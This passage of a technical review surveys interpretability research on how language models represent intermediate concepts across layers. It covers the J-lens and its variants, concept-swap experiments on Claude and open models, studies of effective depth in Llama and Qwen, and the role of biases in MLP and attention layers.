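The J-lens gives one direction for a concept, but other directions might also work, so the researchers built a second representation without the lens. For each intermediate concept, they averaged the residual stream over prompts that implied the concept through different clues and asked different questions about it, then subtracted the average across all the concepts. They split the resulting vector into a J-space component, made of up to 25 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space component accounted for only about 10 to 15% of the vector's variance.

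They then ran swaps on 90 two-hop prompts:

| What they exchanged | Answer changed as expected |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors for the two concepts | 60% |
| J-space component of the averaged vector | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 6% |

For the last row, they held the concept's J-lens coordinates at their normal values while swapping the remainder. This prevented later layers from using the swapped remainder to write the new concept into the J-space. The drop from 28% to 6% suggests that swapping the remainder had worked mostly by causing later layers to do this.

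Part of the J-space's advantage follows from its construction, since the researchers chose its vectors for their effect on the output. But a J-lens vector for China captures the tendency to say "China", and the swap succeeds only if the model gives the answer the question requires, such as "Beijing". The definition of the lens doesn't guarantee this further step.

### The layers that hold these concepts

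The J-lens gives intelligible readouts from about 38% to 92% of the way through Sonnet 4.5's layers. In earlier layers, the scores are close to random noise. In the intelligible range, a few tokens stand out and often stay at the top over several positions, as one would expect of a topic or an intermediate result. In later layers, the top token changes from position to position and usually matches the model's next word.

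All these measurements use the J-lens, so the lower edge might show where the lens starts working and not where the model changes. To check, the researchers gave the model an ambiguous input. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", they followed the text with a blend of two countries' embeddings:

$$e = (1-\beta)\,e_B + \beta\,e_A$$

At each layer, they measured how far the residual stream lay along the line from its state for pure $B$ to its state for pure $A$. In the early layers, this position rose smoothly with $\beta$. From about 38% of depth, it stayed near one end until $\beta$ reached a threshold, then jumped to the other, as if the model had settled on one country. The shift from a smooth to an abrupt response was gradual across layers and happened mostly between about 21% and 42% of depth. It occurred in the full residual stream, so it is not an artefact of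 the lens, but it doesn't show that earlier layers lack concepts.

The researchers also estimated how many J-lens vectors are active at once. They kept adding vectors to an approximation of the stream until another one improved it no more than a random direction would. They typically found about 25, which together explained less than 10% of the stream's variance.

Twenty-five vectors can represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. When Sonnet 4.5 read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words seen so far were in the readout at any point, and only one or two in a single layer. When it read a list of 80 animals, nearly all of them were in the readout after it had read the first few, including animals it had not yet reached. The vectors seemed to represent the category of animals collectively. The animals disappeared from the readout after the model read a few colour words.

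### How the weights spread these concepts

For many parts of a model to use the same concept, their weights have to respond to its direction. To test this for MLPs, the researchers fed a single direction $v$ from layer $l$ into the next layer's MLP and compared the size of the output with the typical output for random directions $r$:

$$\mathrm{gain}(v) = \frac{\lVert \mathrm{MLP}^{l+1}(v)\rVert}{\operatorname{median}_{r}\,\lVert \mathrm{MLP}^{l+1}(r)\rVert}$$

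For J-lens vectors, the gain was about 1 before the middle band, rose to roughly 10 within it and fell again in the last layers. For the directions that individual neurons write to the stream, the gain stayed near 1 throughout. So the MLPs respond unusually strongly to the directions that stand for words. The measure is approximate because an MLP normally receives each direction mixed with many others, and its nonlinearity makes the response depend on the mixture.

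The researchers studied how concepts move between positions by looking for attention heads whose weights both amplify J-lens vectors and copy each one, so that an input vector for "France" produces an output close to the "France" vector. They set the outputs of the top 1% of heads in the middle band to zero. In the most affected layers, 67% of the top 25 J-lens tokens remained, compared with 86% when they zeroed the same number of random heads. The model's next-token prediction changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads.

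Removing these heads greatly reduced performance on one task. The researchers added a concept's J-lens vector while Sonnet 4.5 was reading a question, told the model that someone might have implanted a thought, and asked what it noticed. The model normally named the concept in 54% of cases, but in only 9% without these heads. Removing random heads caused no such drop, so these heads seem to carry concepts from the question to the place where the model answers.

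### What bypasses the J-space

Sonnet 4.5 can use the J-space to draw on a piece of information in one task, and use the same information without the J-space in another. The researchers gave it passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When asked to name the language, the model answered "French", and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens readout in every task, so its presence there didn't mean that the task depended on it.

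In another test, the necessary information didn't appear in the readout until the model was asked to report it. A model has to track the number of characters in each line to continue a text with lines of equal length. Sonnet 4.5 broke its lines in the right places, yet the lens showed no numbers, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties had no effect. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the readout, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65.

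To see what the model could do without these concepts, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position over a range of layers. They kept the vectors for the model's ten most likely output tokens, to avoid deleting the answer itself. With the vectors removed over the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-hop questions fell almost to zero. On ordinary text, most next-token predictions stayed the same.

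The model's performance varied widely across 14 tasks. It still judged sentiment and grammar, answered multiple-choice questions, picked the odd one out and extracted answers from a passage about as well as before. It did worse than an intact Haiku 4.5 on analogies, summaries, translation, simple ciphers, sonnets and quiz questions. Its performance on mathematics problems dropped much less when it wrote out its reasoning, presumably because it could then store intermediate results in the text.

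Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the company's own summary of the research, distinguishes automatic abilities from higher-order thinking and counts recalling simple facts as automatic. The quiz results fit poorly with this, since most of the questions ask for a fact. In every task that the ablations left intact, the model could choose from a few options or copy from the prompt, whereas in the tasks they impaired it had to produce its own answer. That difference could explain much of the pattern, but it can't explain the Spanish experiment, where the swap affected naming one word but not producing whole sentences. The targeted swaps are therefore better evidence for a separate route than the ablations are.

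### Concepts with longer names

The J-lens has one vector per token, so it can only show concepts that have their own token. For "blackmail" it shows "black", and the reader has to guess the rest. It can't show a name like "Taq-i Kisra", but it could show "Iraq" if the tokenizer keeps that word whole. The lens also gives an unstructured list, so if "spider", "legs" and "eight" appear together, the readout doesn't show how the model relates them.

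To handle longer words, the researchers built what they call a template lens. They had Claude write passages that lead up to a given word without including it, and averaged the model's stream at the end of these passages. If $\mu_w$ is this average for word $w$, $\mu$ the average over all words and $\Sigma$ the covariance of the stream, the template is

$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu)$$

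where $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. With about 12,700 such templates, they could perform swaps that the J-lens can't. On a question about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, exchanging Tchaikovsky for Beethoven changed the answer from "Russian" to "German". The template lens worked about equally well for concepts of one to four tokens, while the J-lens became much worse as the names grew longer. But because its vectors come from contexts in which the model is about to say a word, it sometimes skips to the answer in the way the tuned lens does.

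### Reading the early layers

The J-lens is least reliable in the early layers, which are furthest from the output. An error in the derivative at one layer carries over to all earlier layers. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* tests whether this explains the noise in the early layers. The R-lens averages the same kind of matrix but simplifies three steps of the calculation. It treats the divisor in each normalisation as a constant, replaces the slope of each MLP nonlinearity with a simpler factor, and halves the contributions of two branches that an MLP multiplies together, which would otherwise count twice. These changes don't affect the model's output.

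In the prompt "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens showed "Japan" at the token "sushi" in layer 2, while the J-lens first showed it in layer 14. At "Jordan" in the question about Michael Jordan, "basketball" appeared in layer 4 with the R-lens and layer 20 with the J-lens. The R-lens did no better than the J-lens on the smallest models, but its advantage generally grew with model size and was largest on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. On nearly all the models, removing the R-lens directions for intermediate concepts also lowered accuracy on 30 two-hop questions more than removing the J-lens directions did.

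At least in these open models, the early layers contain concepts that a lens can name, and some of the apparent emptiness below the middle band comes from the J-lens itself. This is consistent with the experiment on blended countries, because a model may represent "Japan" from the second layer onwards when the input is clear but need many more layers to settle on one country when the input is unclear.

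Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, refine the method further with the J++ lens. The J-lens gives every position in its training text equal weight, although some positions have very noisy derivatives. The J++ lens groups similar states of the stream, calculates a separate average matrix for each group, and combines these matrices using learned weights. It also adopts the R-lens's changes and filters out tokens that keep appearing without good reason. In Ayonrinde and Lindsey's tests, it found intermediate concepts more reliably than either earlier lens. The learned weights mostly discard groups that give poor readouts, though in principle they could make the lens skip to the answer, as the tuned lens does.

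### Results on other open models

It is less clear how much of this holds outside Claude. Nanda's replication on Qwen confirmed that the lens can find and change English intermediate concepts in prompts written in other languages, and that it shows the correct spelling of a mistyped word. Swapping a concept the model had silently chosen had a weak positive effect on what it then named. The layers again fell into bands, but the edges were less distinct, and there were perhaps two or three bands where Sonnet 4.5 has one.

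Elie, in *J-space, open models*, also found layer bands in smaller open models, and measured how long a change to the stream continues to affect the output. The effect faded steadily with distance in every layer, and faster in the middle band than in the early layers. The middle layers therefore don't seem to hold a concept in place for long, and later positions may have to retrieve it through attention. This evidence is weak because Elie says that an AI model ran most of the experiments and wrote most of the text, and that he is not an expert in the field.

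A test on GPT-2 had worse results. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the J-lens ranked the correct answer lower than the logit lens did in all 11 layers tested, and that using 150 text sequences instead of 30 made little difference. The Anthropic researchers also found that the J-lens was the worst of the three lenses at predicting Sonnet 4.5's next token. But in the GPT-2 test, the J-lens also lost on a task chosen to favour it. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and nobody has yet established how large a model must be before it keeps intermediate concepts in a form the J-lens can read.

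## A test on Llama 3.1 70B of whether later layers build on earlier ones

If a model has to find Texas before it can find Austin, the layers that find Austin must come after the ones that find Texas. A four-hop question should then need more layers than a two-hop one. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, looked for this pattern in Llama 3.1 70B, an 80-layer model from Meta, and in other models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and OLMo 2 families. They didn't find it, and their results are the strongest evidence against the idea that models build concepts step by step through all their layers.

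Csordás and colleagues found that greater depth strongly predicted higher benchmark scores across 132 open models, even after they accounted for width. A deeper model might score higher because it can carry out more steps in sequence, or because it carries out the same steps as a shallow model more gradually and precisely.

### How much each layer adds

Write $\Delta^{l} = h^{l} - h^{l-1}$ for the vector that layer $l$ adds to the residual stream at one position. The first two measurements compare its length and its direction with those of the stream:

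$$r^{l} = \frac{\lVert \Delta^{l} \rVert}{\lVert h^{l-1} \rVert}, \qquad c^{l} = \cos\big(\Delta^{l}, h^{l-1}\big)$$

On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths problems, $r^{l}$ dropped sharply near the middle of the Llama models and stayed low until the last few layers. The drop occurs partly because the stream's norm grows with depth, so an addition of the same size makes up a smaller share of it. The share is still a sensible measure because each layer rescales the stream before using it.

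The cosine $c^{l}$ compares a layer's addition with what the stream already contains. A value near zero means the layer is writing in a new direction, a negative value means it partly cancels the existing contents, and a positive value means it strengthens them. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) repeated the measurement on Qwen 2.5 models in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*. The values were mostly negative in the first half of the layers and turned positive after a sharp transition near the middle. This suggests that the first half rewrites the stream and the second half mostly reinforces it.

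### Skipping layers and erasing tokens

To test whether later layers use what a layer adds, Csordás and colleagues skipped one layer at a time. They set $\bar h^{s} = \bar h^{s-1}$ at every position up to a chosen point in the text, where the bar marks the altered run. They then measured how much this changed the additions of each later layer $l$ at the positions after that point:

$$\mathrm{effect}(s \to l) = \max\, \frac{\lVert \Delta^{l} - \bar\Delta^{l} \rVert}{\lVert \Delta^{l} \rVert}$$

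The researchers measured the maximum effect over prompts and positions. In Llama 3.1 70B, skipping a layer in the second half had a much weaker effect than skipping one in the first half. Skipping a late layer clearly changed the model's prediction of the next token at the same position, but hardly changed its predictions at later positions.

Another test, residual erasure, finds the depth after which the answer no longer depends on what the residual stream holds at a given token. Csordás and colleagues replaced the stream at one token, after one layer, with an average vector and measured how much the answer's probabilities changed. On an arithmetic problem and a two-hop question, erasing tokens in the second half of the layers had minimal effect. In the arithmetic problem, the numbers for later steps stopped mattering at about the same depth as those for earlier steps. The researchers concluded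 that the model was not composing the steps.

The measurement doesn't fully support that conclusion. A model could copy all the numbers to the last position early and then combine them there one at a time. In that case, erasure would show when the model had finished collecting the numbers, but not when it had finished calculating.

Unlike the other models, Qwen 3 32B used all its layers, and its late layers mattered more than its early ones. Its early layers seemed to work independently of one another, and it started to combine information across positions only around layer 40. Even so, later steps did not use more depth than earlier ones.

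### More hops and harder problems

The depth score condenses the skipping test into one number. If $e_l$ is the average effect of skipping layer $l$ on later layers or on the output, counted only at later positions, the score is the average layer number weighted by effect:

$$d = \sum_{l} l \cdot \frac{e_l}{\sum_m e_m}$$

A model that relies more on its later layers gets a higher score. Csordás and colleagues computed the score for questions from MQuAKE, a dataset of factual questions with up to four hops, and for problems from MATH, which are rated by difficulty. They used 20 random examples for each number of hops and each difficulty level. The score did not rise with the number of hops or with difficulty.

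They also tested whether a deep model computes things that a shallow one doesn't. They trained linear maps to predict each of the 48 layers of Qwen 2.5 14B from each of the 28 layers of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, for a total of 1,344 maps. If the larger model used its extra layers for new kinds of computation, some of them should be hard to predict from any layer of the smaller model. Instead, each layer was easiest to predict from the layer at the same relative depth, so the larger model looked like a stretched version of the smaller one.

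This result covers a single pair of models and is weak evidence against composition. If both models found a bridge entity a third of the way through their layers and the answer halfway through, their layers would match in the same way. The maps suggest that the deeper model doesn't add new steps, but they don't show how many steps either model takes.

Csordás and colleagues concluded that the second half of the layers mostly refines the probabilities for the current token, and that models use the same amount of computation on easy and hard problems.

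### Deleting, swapping and reordering layers

Earlier experiments had shown that models can still work with a layer missing. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models, using a million tokens of text. The models kept 72 to 95% of their original top predictions, but performance collapsed when the first layer was changed. Swapping two middle layers did less damage than deleting one, which suggests that the order of some neighbouring operations matters little.

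From these and other measurements, Lad and colleagues proposed four stages of inference:

- **Detokenization.** The first layers join word pieces and names, with attention concentrated on nearby tokens.
- **Feature engineering.** Layers up to about the middle build features of the text. Probes become more accurate, but logit lens readouts hardly move towards the final prediction.
- **Prediction ensembling.** From about the middle, many components each promote or suppress candidate tokens. The result resembles a vote, so losing one component changes little.
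- **Residual sharpening.** The last layers suppress leftover features and unwanted tokens.

Lad and colleagues caution that the stages overlap and describe averages, and that individual tokens may follow a different pattern. Csordás and colleagues accept the broad outline but question part of the evidence. For example, attention to the previous five tokens declines with depth, but this may only mean that attention spreads over more tokens.

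*Transformer Layers as Painters* (Sun, Pickett and colleagues, 2024) made larger changes to Llama 2 7B, running its middle layers in reverse order, in random order, or in parallel on the same input with their outputs averaged. Scores on most benchmarks fell gradually as more layers were involved. Replacing every middle layer with a copy of the central one hurt the model most, even more than removing the middle layers, so the layers do different things. Scores on mathematical and reasoning benchmarks fell fastest, and GSM8K scores collapsed when the layers ran in parallel, as expected if some steps within a forward pass depend on earlier ones. GSM8K is an imperfect test of this, because the model writes out its reasoning and an error in one token can ruin the rest.

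### Middle layers as summaries of a text

If late layers concentrate on the next token, a middle layer should provide better information about the text as a whole. Researchers test this by using the vectors from one layer as an embedding, which summarizes a text for a separate program such as a classifier. According to *Layer by Layer* (2025), some intermediate layer beat the final one on nearly every task in a standard set of embedding tests. The average improvement was between 2 and 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) reports similar gains on 24 classification tasks in Qwen3, Llama3 and Gemma3 models, with the best results at about 60% of depth on average.

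The evidence that the final layer is weak is stronger than the evidence for any particular best depth. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that scores improve up to the middle layers, dip, and then rise to a peak in the last few layers, though not always in the very last. As with any probe, the information that helps a classifier may not be information the model itself uses.

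An experiment on small transformers helps explain what the second half of the layers might be doing. Parley (2026), in *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, trained the models to complete sentences from artificial grammars with known structure. The best possible method has two passes. The first combines tokens into phrases and phrases into larger phrases. The second works back down from the largest phrases to the missing token, with each step using the result of the one before. Using probes, Parley found the most abstract structure in the middle layers, while the second half gradually refined the prediction. If the network follows this method, it refines the prediction by composing several steps, so evidence for refinement doesn't rule out composition.

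### Later tests of effective depth

Hu and colleagues extended the tests to Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They defined effective depth in three ways: where the average cosine turns positive, where the logit lens readout gets halfway to the final output, and where the readout's top five tokens begin to overlap with the final top five. They compared effective depth on everyday text completion (HellaSwag), grade-school maths (GSM8K) and a high-school maths competition (AIME 2024). The table shows the results for the versions trained to follow instructions, as a share of all layers.

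| Measure | Model | HellaSwag | GSM8K | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 7B | 64% | 75% | 68% |
| Cosine | 32B | 69% | 73% | 69% |
| Distance to final output | 7B | 93% | 93% | 93% |
| Distance to final output | 32B | 95% | 92% | 92% |
| Overlap of top five | 7B | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Overlap of top five | 32B | 97% | 95% | 95% |

None of the measures rises steadily with difficulty. Training models to write long chains of thought made no clear difference to them either, so those models probably reason better because they write more, not because they do more per token. The measures differ on where the useful layers end. The cosine measure indicates that a model finishes its main work about two-thirds to three-quarters of the way up, while the other two indicate that the prediction takes shape only in the last tenth of the layers. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the measures are also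 unstable. One 1.5B model had an effective depth of 7% on GSM8K and 89% on AIME by the same measure.

Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, offer an explanation for why so many layers seem interchangeable. Suppose each of $L$ layers makes its own estimate of the same overall change to the stream, with an independent error $\varepsilon_l$. If $h^{*}$ is the ideal final state, averaging the estimates gives

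$$h^{L} - h^{*} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \varepsilon_l, \qquad \lVert h^{L} - h^{*} \rVert \sim \frac{1}{\sqrt{L}}$$

Near the ideal state, the extra prediction error grows with the square of this distance, so it should shrink as $1/L$. Liu and colleagues fitted about 200 training results from the Chinchilla family of models and found that the part of the error due to depth shrank roughly as $1/L^{1.2 \pm 0.3}$. In Pythia-410m, the middle layers changed 99.6% of tokens by similar small amounts.

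These are averages over ordinary text, most of which requires no chain of facts. Liu and colleagues also allow for a weaker form of composition, in which groups of layers carry out different steps and the layers within each group average out one another's errors. They found two such groups in Pythia-12B. They gave the model the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", corrupted the name's embeddings, and then restored the original vector at one position and layer at a time. Restoring it helped in an earlier group of layers, which gathers information about the Space Needle, and in a later group, which produces "Seattle". If this is typical, a model can lose any single layer without much harm but still need the two groups in the right order.

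The choice of test also affects how important late layers appear. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, removed layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Removing anything but the earliest layers did little damage when the models only had to assign probabilities to given answers, but middle and late layers also mattered when the models had to write the answer. On GSM8K, removing layer 6, 23 or 35 of Qwen3-8B greatly reduced accuracy, in the worst cases by more than 50 percentage points. Layer 35 is the last layer, so removing it may have disrupted the model's output rather than a reasoning step.

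### A test with longer chains of relations

Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) present the main challenge to Csordás and colleagues' result in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*. They suspected that loosely defined difficulty levels and averaging over many tokens had hidden the effect. They wrote short stories that state a chain of 2 to 10 family relations and end with a phrase such as "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's". The answer is always a single token, so the model has to work it out in one forward pass.

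With 100 stories for each chain length, logit lens readouts improved at the same layer for short and long chains in most of the smaller models. In the largest ones, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the answers to short chains emerged several layers earlier. This may partly reflect confidence, because an answer to which the model gives a higher probability will also appear more clearly in the readout at an early layer.

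Patching provides evidence that doesn't depend on the lens. Curth and colleagues changed one relation in a story, then restored the original vector at that word at different layers. In longer stories, restoring it stopped working at an earlier layer, so the information had spread to other positions by then. The models therefore began combining relations in earlier layers when a story contained more of them. These tests used at most 30 stories per setting, and GPT-2 large did not show this pattern.

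The researchers then trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task. When they updated all the weights, the models used more layers for longer chains and solved them later in the network, but lost their general language ability and did worse on chains longer than those in training. When they updated only the attention weights, the models kept their language ability and handled longer chains, but answers appeared in the lens at similar depths for all chain lengths. Curth and colleagues suggest that a general model can't use all its layers for such chains because some must do other work, such as detokenization.

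Csordás and colleagues also found that small models they trained from scratch on arithmetic used more depth for later steps, especially when the models learned to predict only the answers. Fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B on the same kind of problem had only a marginal effect. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) reports that models that gain layers gradually during training have higher depth scores on MATH and MQuAKE than conventionally trained ones. So the limited use of late layers is not inevitable in transformers.

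### Intermediate results in late layers

Csordás and colleagues' conclusion conflicts most clearly with the arithmetic experiment on Claude Opus 4.5. The model computed 21, 42 and 49 in order, all in the last third of its layers. Each result depended on the one before, so layers in the second half were building on results from other layers in that half. Sonnet 4.5 also has readable intermediate concepts well past its middle layers. The conclusion therefore can't hold for every model and task.

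Differences between models probably explain part of the conflict. Opus 4.5 is much more capable than Llama 3.1 70B, the arithmetic result failed to replicate in Qwen 3.6 27B, and Qwen 3 32B uses its late layers differently from some other open models. Smaller models can keep using their input past the middle layers. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, asked three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters questions such as which month is two months from March. Changing the representation of a month or number in the question affected the answer through roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, while changing the predicted month at the last position affected it mainly in the last third.

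Two-hop questions may not create a conflict, because both steps can fit into the first half of the layers. In Llama 2 13B, Biran and colleagues found that both the bridge entity and the answer appeared before the halfway point on average. Such a model composes two facts and then uses more than half its layers for other work. Back-patching, which returns information to lower layers, is also consistent with this.

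The lack of extra depth for longer chains is harder to explain, but the number of hops may not reliably indicate how many steps a model takes. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) inserted vectors from MQuAKE questions into a separate prompt to see which entities they contained. On four-hop questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the final answer became readable at the last position at layer 4.2 on average, before the first bridge entity became readable at the subject, at layer 5.6. On two-hop questions, the bridge entity came first, at layer 4.6, and the answer followed at layer 10.1. GPT-J, an older model, did not show this reversal on four-hop questions in the same test.

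The researchers propose that early layers recall many related facts at once and later attention layers select among them. Some early answers may also be guesses based on associations between words in the question. In either case, the model doesn't work through the four hops in order, and a four-hop question may need no more depth than a two-hop one. Even a model that composes all the relations could combine them in pairs, so four hops would take two rounds instead of four.

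The depth score could also miss extra computation because it counts only effects at later positions. A model may compute the first token of an answer entirely at the last position of the question, and once that token is in the text, later tokens have less need of the computation behind it. The later tokens of an answer are also easier to predict. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) found that on MQuAKE facts, the first token of an answer emerged at much deeper layers than the second and third. Sampling several positions within the answer therefore gives less weight to the token that needs the most depth.

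The score is also an average layer number, so it can stay the same while a model uses more layers. Suppose a short chain depends equally on layers 20 to 40 and a longer one on layers 10 to 50. Both score 30, although the longer chain uses about twice as many layers. The models that Curth and colleagues trained did use a wider range of layers for longer chains, starting to combine relations at earlier layers and finishing at later ones.

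Finally, measurements based on the length of whole vectors may miss a small but important component. The J-lens vectors in Sonnet 4.5 account for only a small part of the stream, yet swapping two of them can change the answer. A late layer could therefore write a concept that affects the answer while barely changing the stream's length or direction.

These explanations are inferences from experiments on different models and questions. A direct test would swap intermediate concepts in Llama 3.1 70B on the questions used for the depth score, after removing those the model can answer by association. If the last layer at which a swap changes the answer is later for questions with more hops, the depth score fails to detect composition. Otherwise, longer chains use no more of the model's depth than shorter ones.

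## What weights and biases do when two concepts are combined

Replacing the concept of Texas with California inside Claude 3.5 Haiku changed its answer from Austin to Sacramento, so later layers must use the state to find its capital. The swap doesn't show how the weights in those layers turn "Texas" and "capital" into "Austin". The calculation for a single neuron is simple enough to do by hand, but researchers have only recently begun to split a whole model's weights into parts they can interpret.

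### One neuron with two inputs

Suppose the residual stream contains two concepts with strengths $a$ and $b$, along perpendicular directions of length one. If a neuron's input vector is the sum of these directions, its dot product with the stream is $a + b$. Many models then add a bias, a number learned in training that stays the same whatever the input. ReLU, one of the simplest nonlinearities, replaces negative results with zero. With a bias of −1.5, the neuron's activation is

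$$\max(0,\; a + b - 1.5)$$

The table compares this with a smaller bias and with none.

| $a$ | $b$ | No bias | Bias −0.5 | Bias −1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Without a bias, the neuron responds to either concept, and its response to both is the sum of its responses to each. With a bias of −1.5, it responds to the pair but not to either concept alone. The bias also filters out interference. If one concept has strength 1 and overlapping features add 0.3, the total of 1.3 stays below the threshold of 1.5. The strongly negative biases that Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues found in early Pythia neurons would have this effect.

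The last row shows a weakness of this design. One concept at double strength activates the neuron as much as both concepts do at normal strength. Models rescale the stream before each MLP, which limits the problem but doesn't remove it.

Most current open models use gated units instead. A gated neuron has two input vectors, and the model multiplies the results:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(m) = \sum_u \mathrm{SiLU}\big(m\cdot w_u^{\mathrm{gate}}\big)\,\big(m\cdot w_u^{\mathrm{up}}\big)\,w_u^{\mathrm{out}}, \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

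SiLU hardly changes large positive numbers and brings large negative ones close to zero. If the gate's dot product is 3 and the other dot product, called the up value, is 2, the activation is about 2.86 × 2, or 5.7. If either dot product is 0, the activation is 0, however large the other is. So the product detects the combination without a bias, and one strong concept can't produce an activation by itself.

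A gated neuron can also write in two opposite directions. With a gate of 3 and an up value of −2, the activation is −5.7, so the neuron subtracts 5.7 times its output vector. With a gate of −3 and an up value of 2, the activation is only about −0.3, because the gate is almost closed.

Details vary between models. Türkoğlu (2026) compares open models' code in *The novelty exposed* and notes that Google's Gemma uses a different function for the gate. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the gated units in two models with downloadable weights as unconventional, with limits on their values and an extra connection, so the figures above would not match these models exactly.

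### Writing a new direction

Training can point a neuron's output vector in any direction. A neuron that responds to "Texas" and "capital" together could have an output vector that points along "Austin", even if the residual stream contained nothing in that direction before. Later layers can then use "Austin" like any other concept.

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2021), Geva, Schuster and colleagues described each neuron as a memory entry. Its input vector is a key that matches certain patterns in the text, and its output vector is a value scaled by how strongly the key matches. In 2022, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues applied the unembedding to the output vectors and found that many promote groups of related words.

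This description fits the arithmetic, but remembering and combining are less distinct than it suggests. A neuron that responds to "Texas" and "capital" by writing "Austin" retrieves a stored fact and combines two concepts in the same step. The difference matters for combinations that were not in the training data, because the model has no stored fact to retrieve but may still handle them by adding or multiplying general features. Like the logit lens, reading output vectors through the unembedding can miss vectors that matter only for what later layers compute from them.

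### Biases in attention

Attention can have biases too, and developers disagree about whether to include them. According to Türkoğlu, Alibaba's Qwen2, unlike Llama, has biases on its queries, keys and values, the three vectors that attention computes from each token. Alibaba removed them in Qwen3 and normalises queries and keys instead, which its developers say keeps training stable. *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (2026) mentions that OpenAI's gpt-oss models have biases on all three, and also in the routers that choose which of many alternative MLPs will process a token.

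The three biases have very different effects, which Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023), in *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention*, worked out mathematically. A head computes a query $q_i = W_q x_i + b_q$ for the current token and a key $W_k x_j + b_k$ for each token it might attend to. Apart from a scaling factor, the score for token $j$ is

$$q_i\cdot(W_k x_j + b_k) = q_i\cdot W_k x_j + q_i\cdot b_k$$

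The last term is the same for every $j$. The softmax that turns scores into attention weights $p_{ij}$ depends only on differences between scores, so the key bias cancels out. The query bias adds $b_q\cdot W_k x_j$, which varies from token to token, so it can make a head attend more to certain tokens whatever the current token is.

The value bias passes straight through to the output, because the attention weights sum to one:

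$$\sum_j p_{ij}\,(W_v x_j + b_v) = \sum_j p_{ij}\,W_v x_j + b_v$$

It therefore adds the same vector at every position, for every text.

To check this, Namazifar and colleagues replaced biases in versions of RoBERTa-large, an older language model, with random numbers between −5 and 5. On a sentiment test, accuracy stayed at 96.4% with random key biases, but fell to 70.1% with random query biases and 49.1% with random value biases. Random values this large could do damage even if the original biases mattered little, so these figures measure the model's sensitivity to changed biases rather than its normal reliance on them. They also trained a small GPT-2 from scratch without key biases, and its average loss was 2.9250, compared with 2.9251 with them.

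The query bias helps join word pieces. In Kamoda and colleagues' formula for GPT-2's first layer, it supplies the term $b\,p_j^{\top}$, which helps a head favour nearby tokens. The formula omits the key bias because it would cancel out.

The proof assumes that a token's position doesn't change how the head compares queries with keys. This assumption fails in models with rotary position encoding, such as gpt-oss, which rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on position. The key bias then contributes $q_i^{\top} R_{\tau}\, b_k$ to the attention score, where $R_{\tau}$ is the rotation for the distance $\tau$ between the two tokens. This term varies with distance, so it doesn't cancel. A key bias could therefore make a head prefer tokens a certain distance away, and it is redundant only in models like GPT-2 and RoBERTa.

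Gpt-oss has one more kind of attention bias. OpenAI adds a learned term to the denominator of each head's softmax, which lets the head attend to nothing. If $s_{ij}$ is the score for token $j$ and $\beta$ is the bias, the attention weight is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{\beta} + \sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}$$

If two tokens both have a score of 0 and the bias is also 0, each token gets a third of the attention and the remaining third is assigned to no token. The tokens' weights no longer sum to one, so in these models the value bias contributes less when a head gives the tokens little total attention.

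### Biases that models make for themselves

Models without explicit attention biases seem to develop substitutes for them. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found a few extremely large values, called massive activations, in the residual streams of many models. In Llama-2-7B, the largest was about 2,600, over 10,000 times the median. A text had at most four, always in the same two coordinates of the vector, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. They appeared abruptly in layer 2 and stayed nearly constant until layer 30.

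Sun and colleagues tested what these numbers do by changing them in layer 2:

| Massive activations in Llama-2-7B | Average accuracy on five benchmarks |
|---|---|
| unchanged | 68.95% |
| set to zero | 36.75% |
| set to their average over 100 texts | 68.94% |

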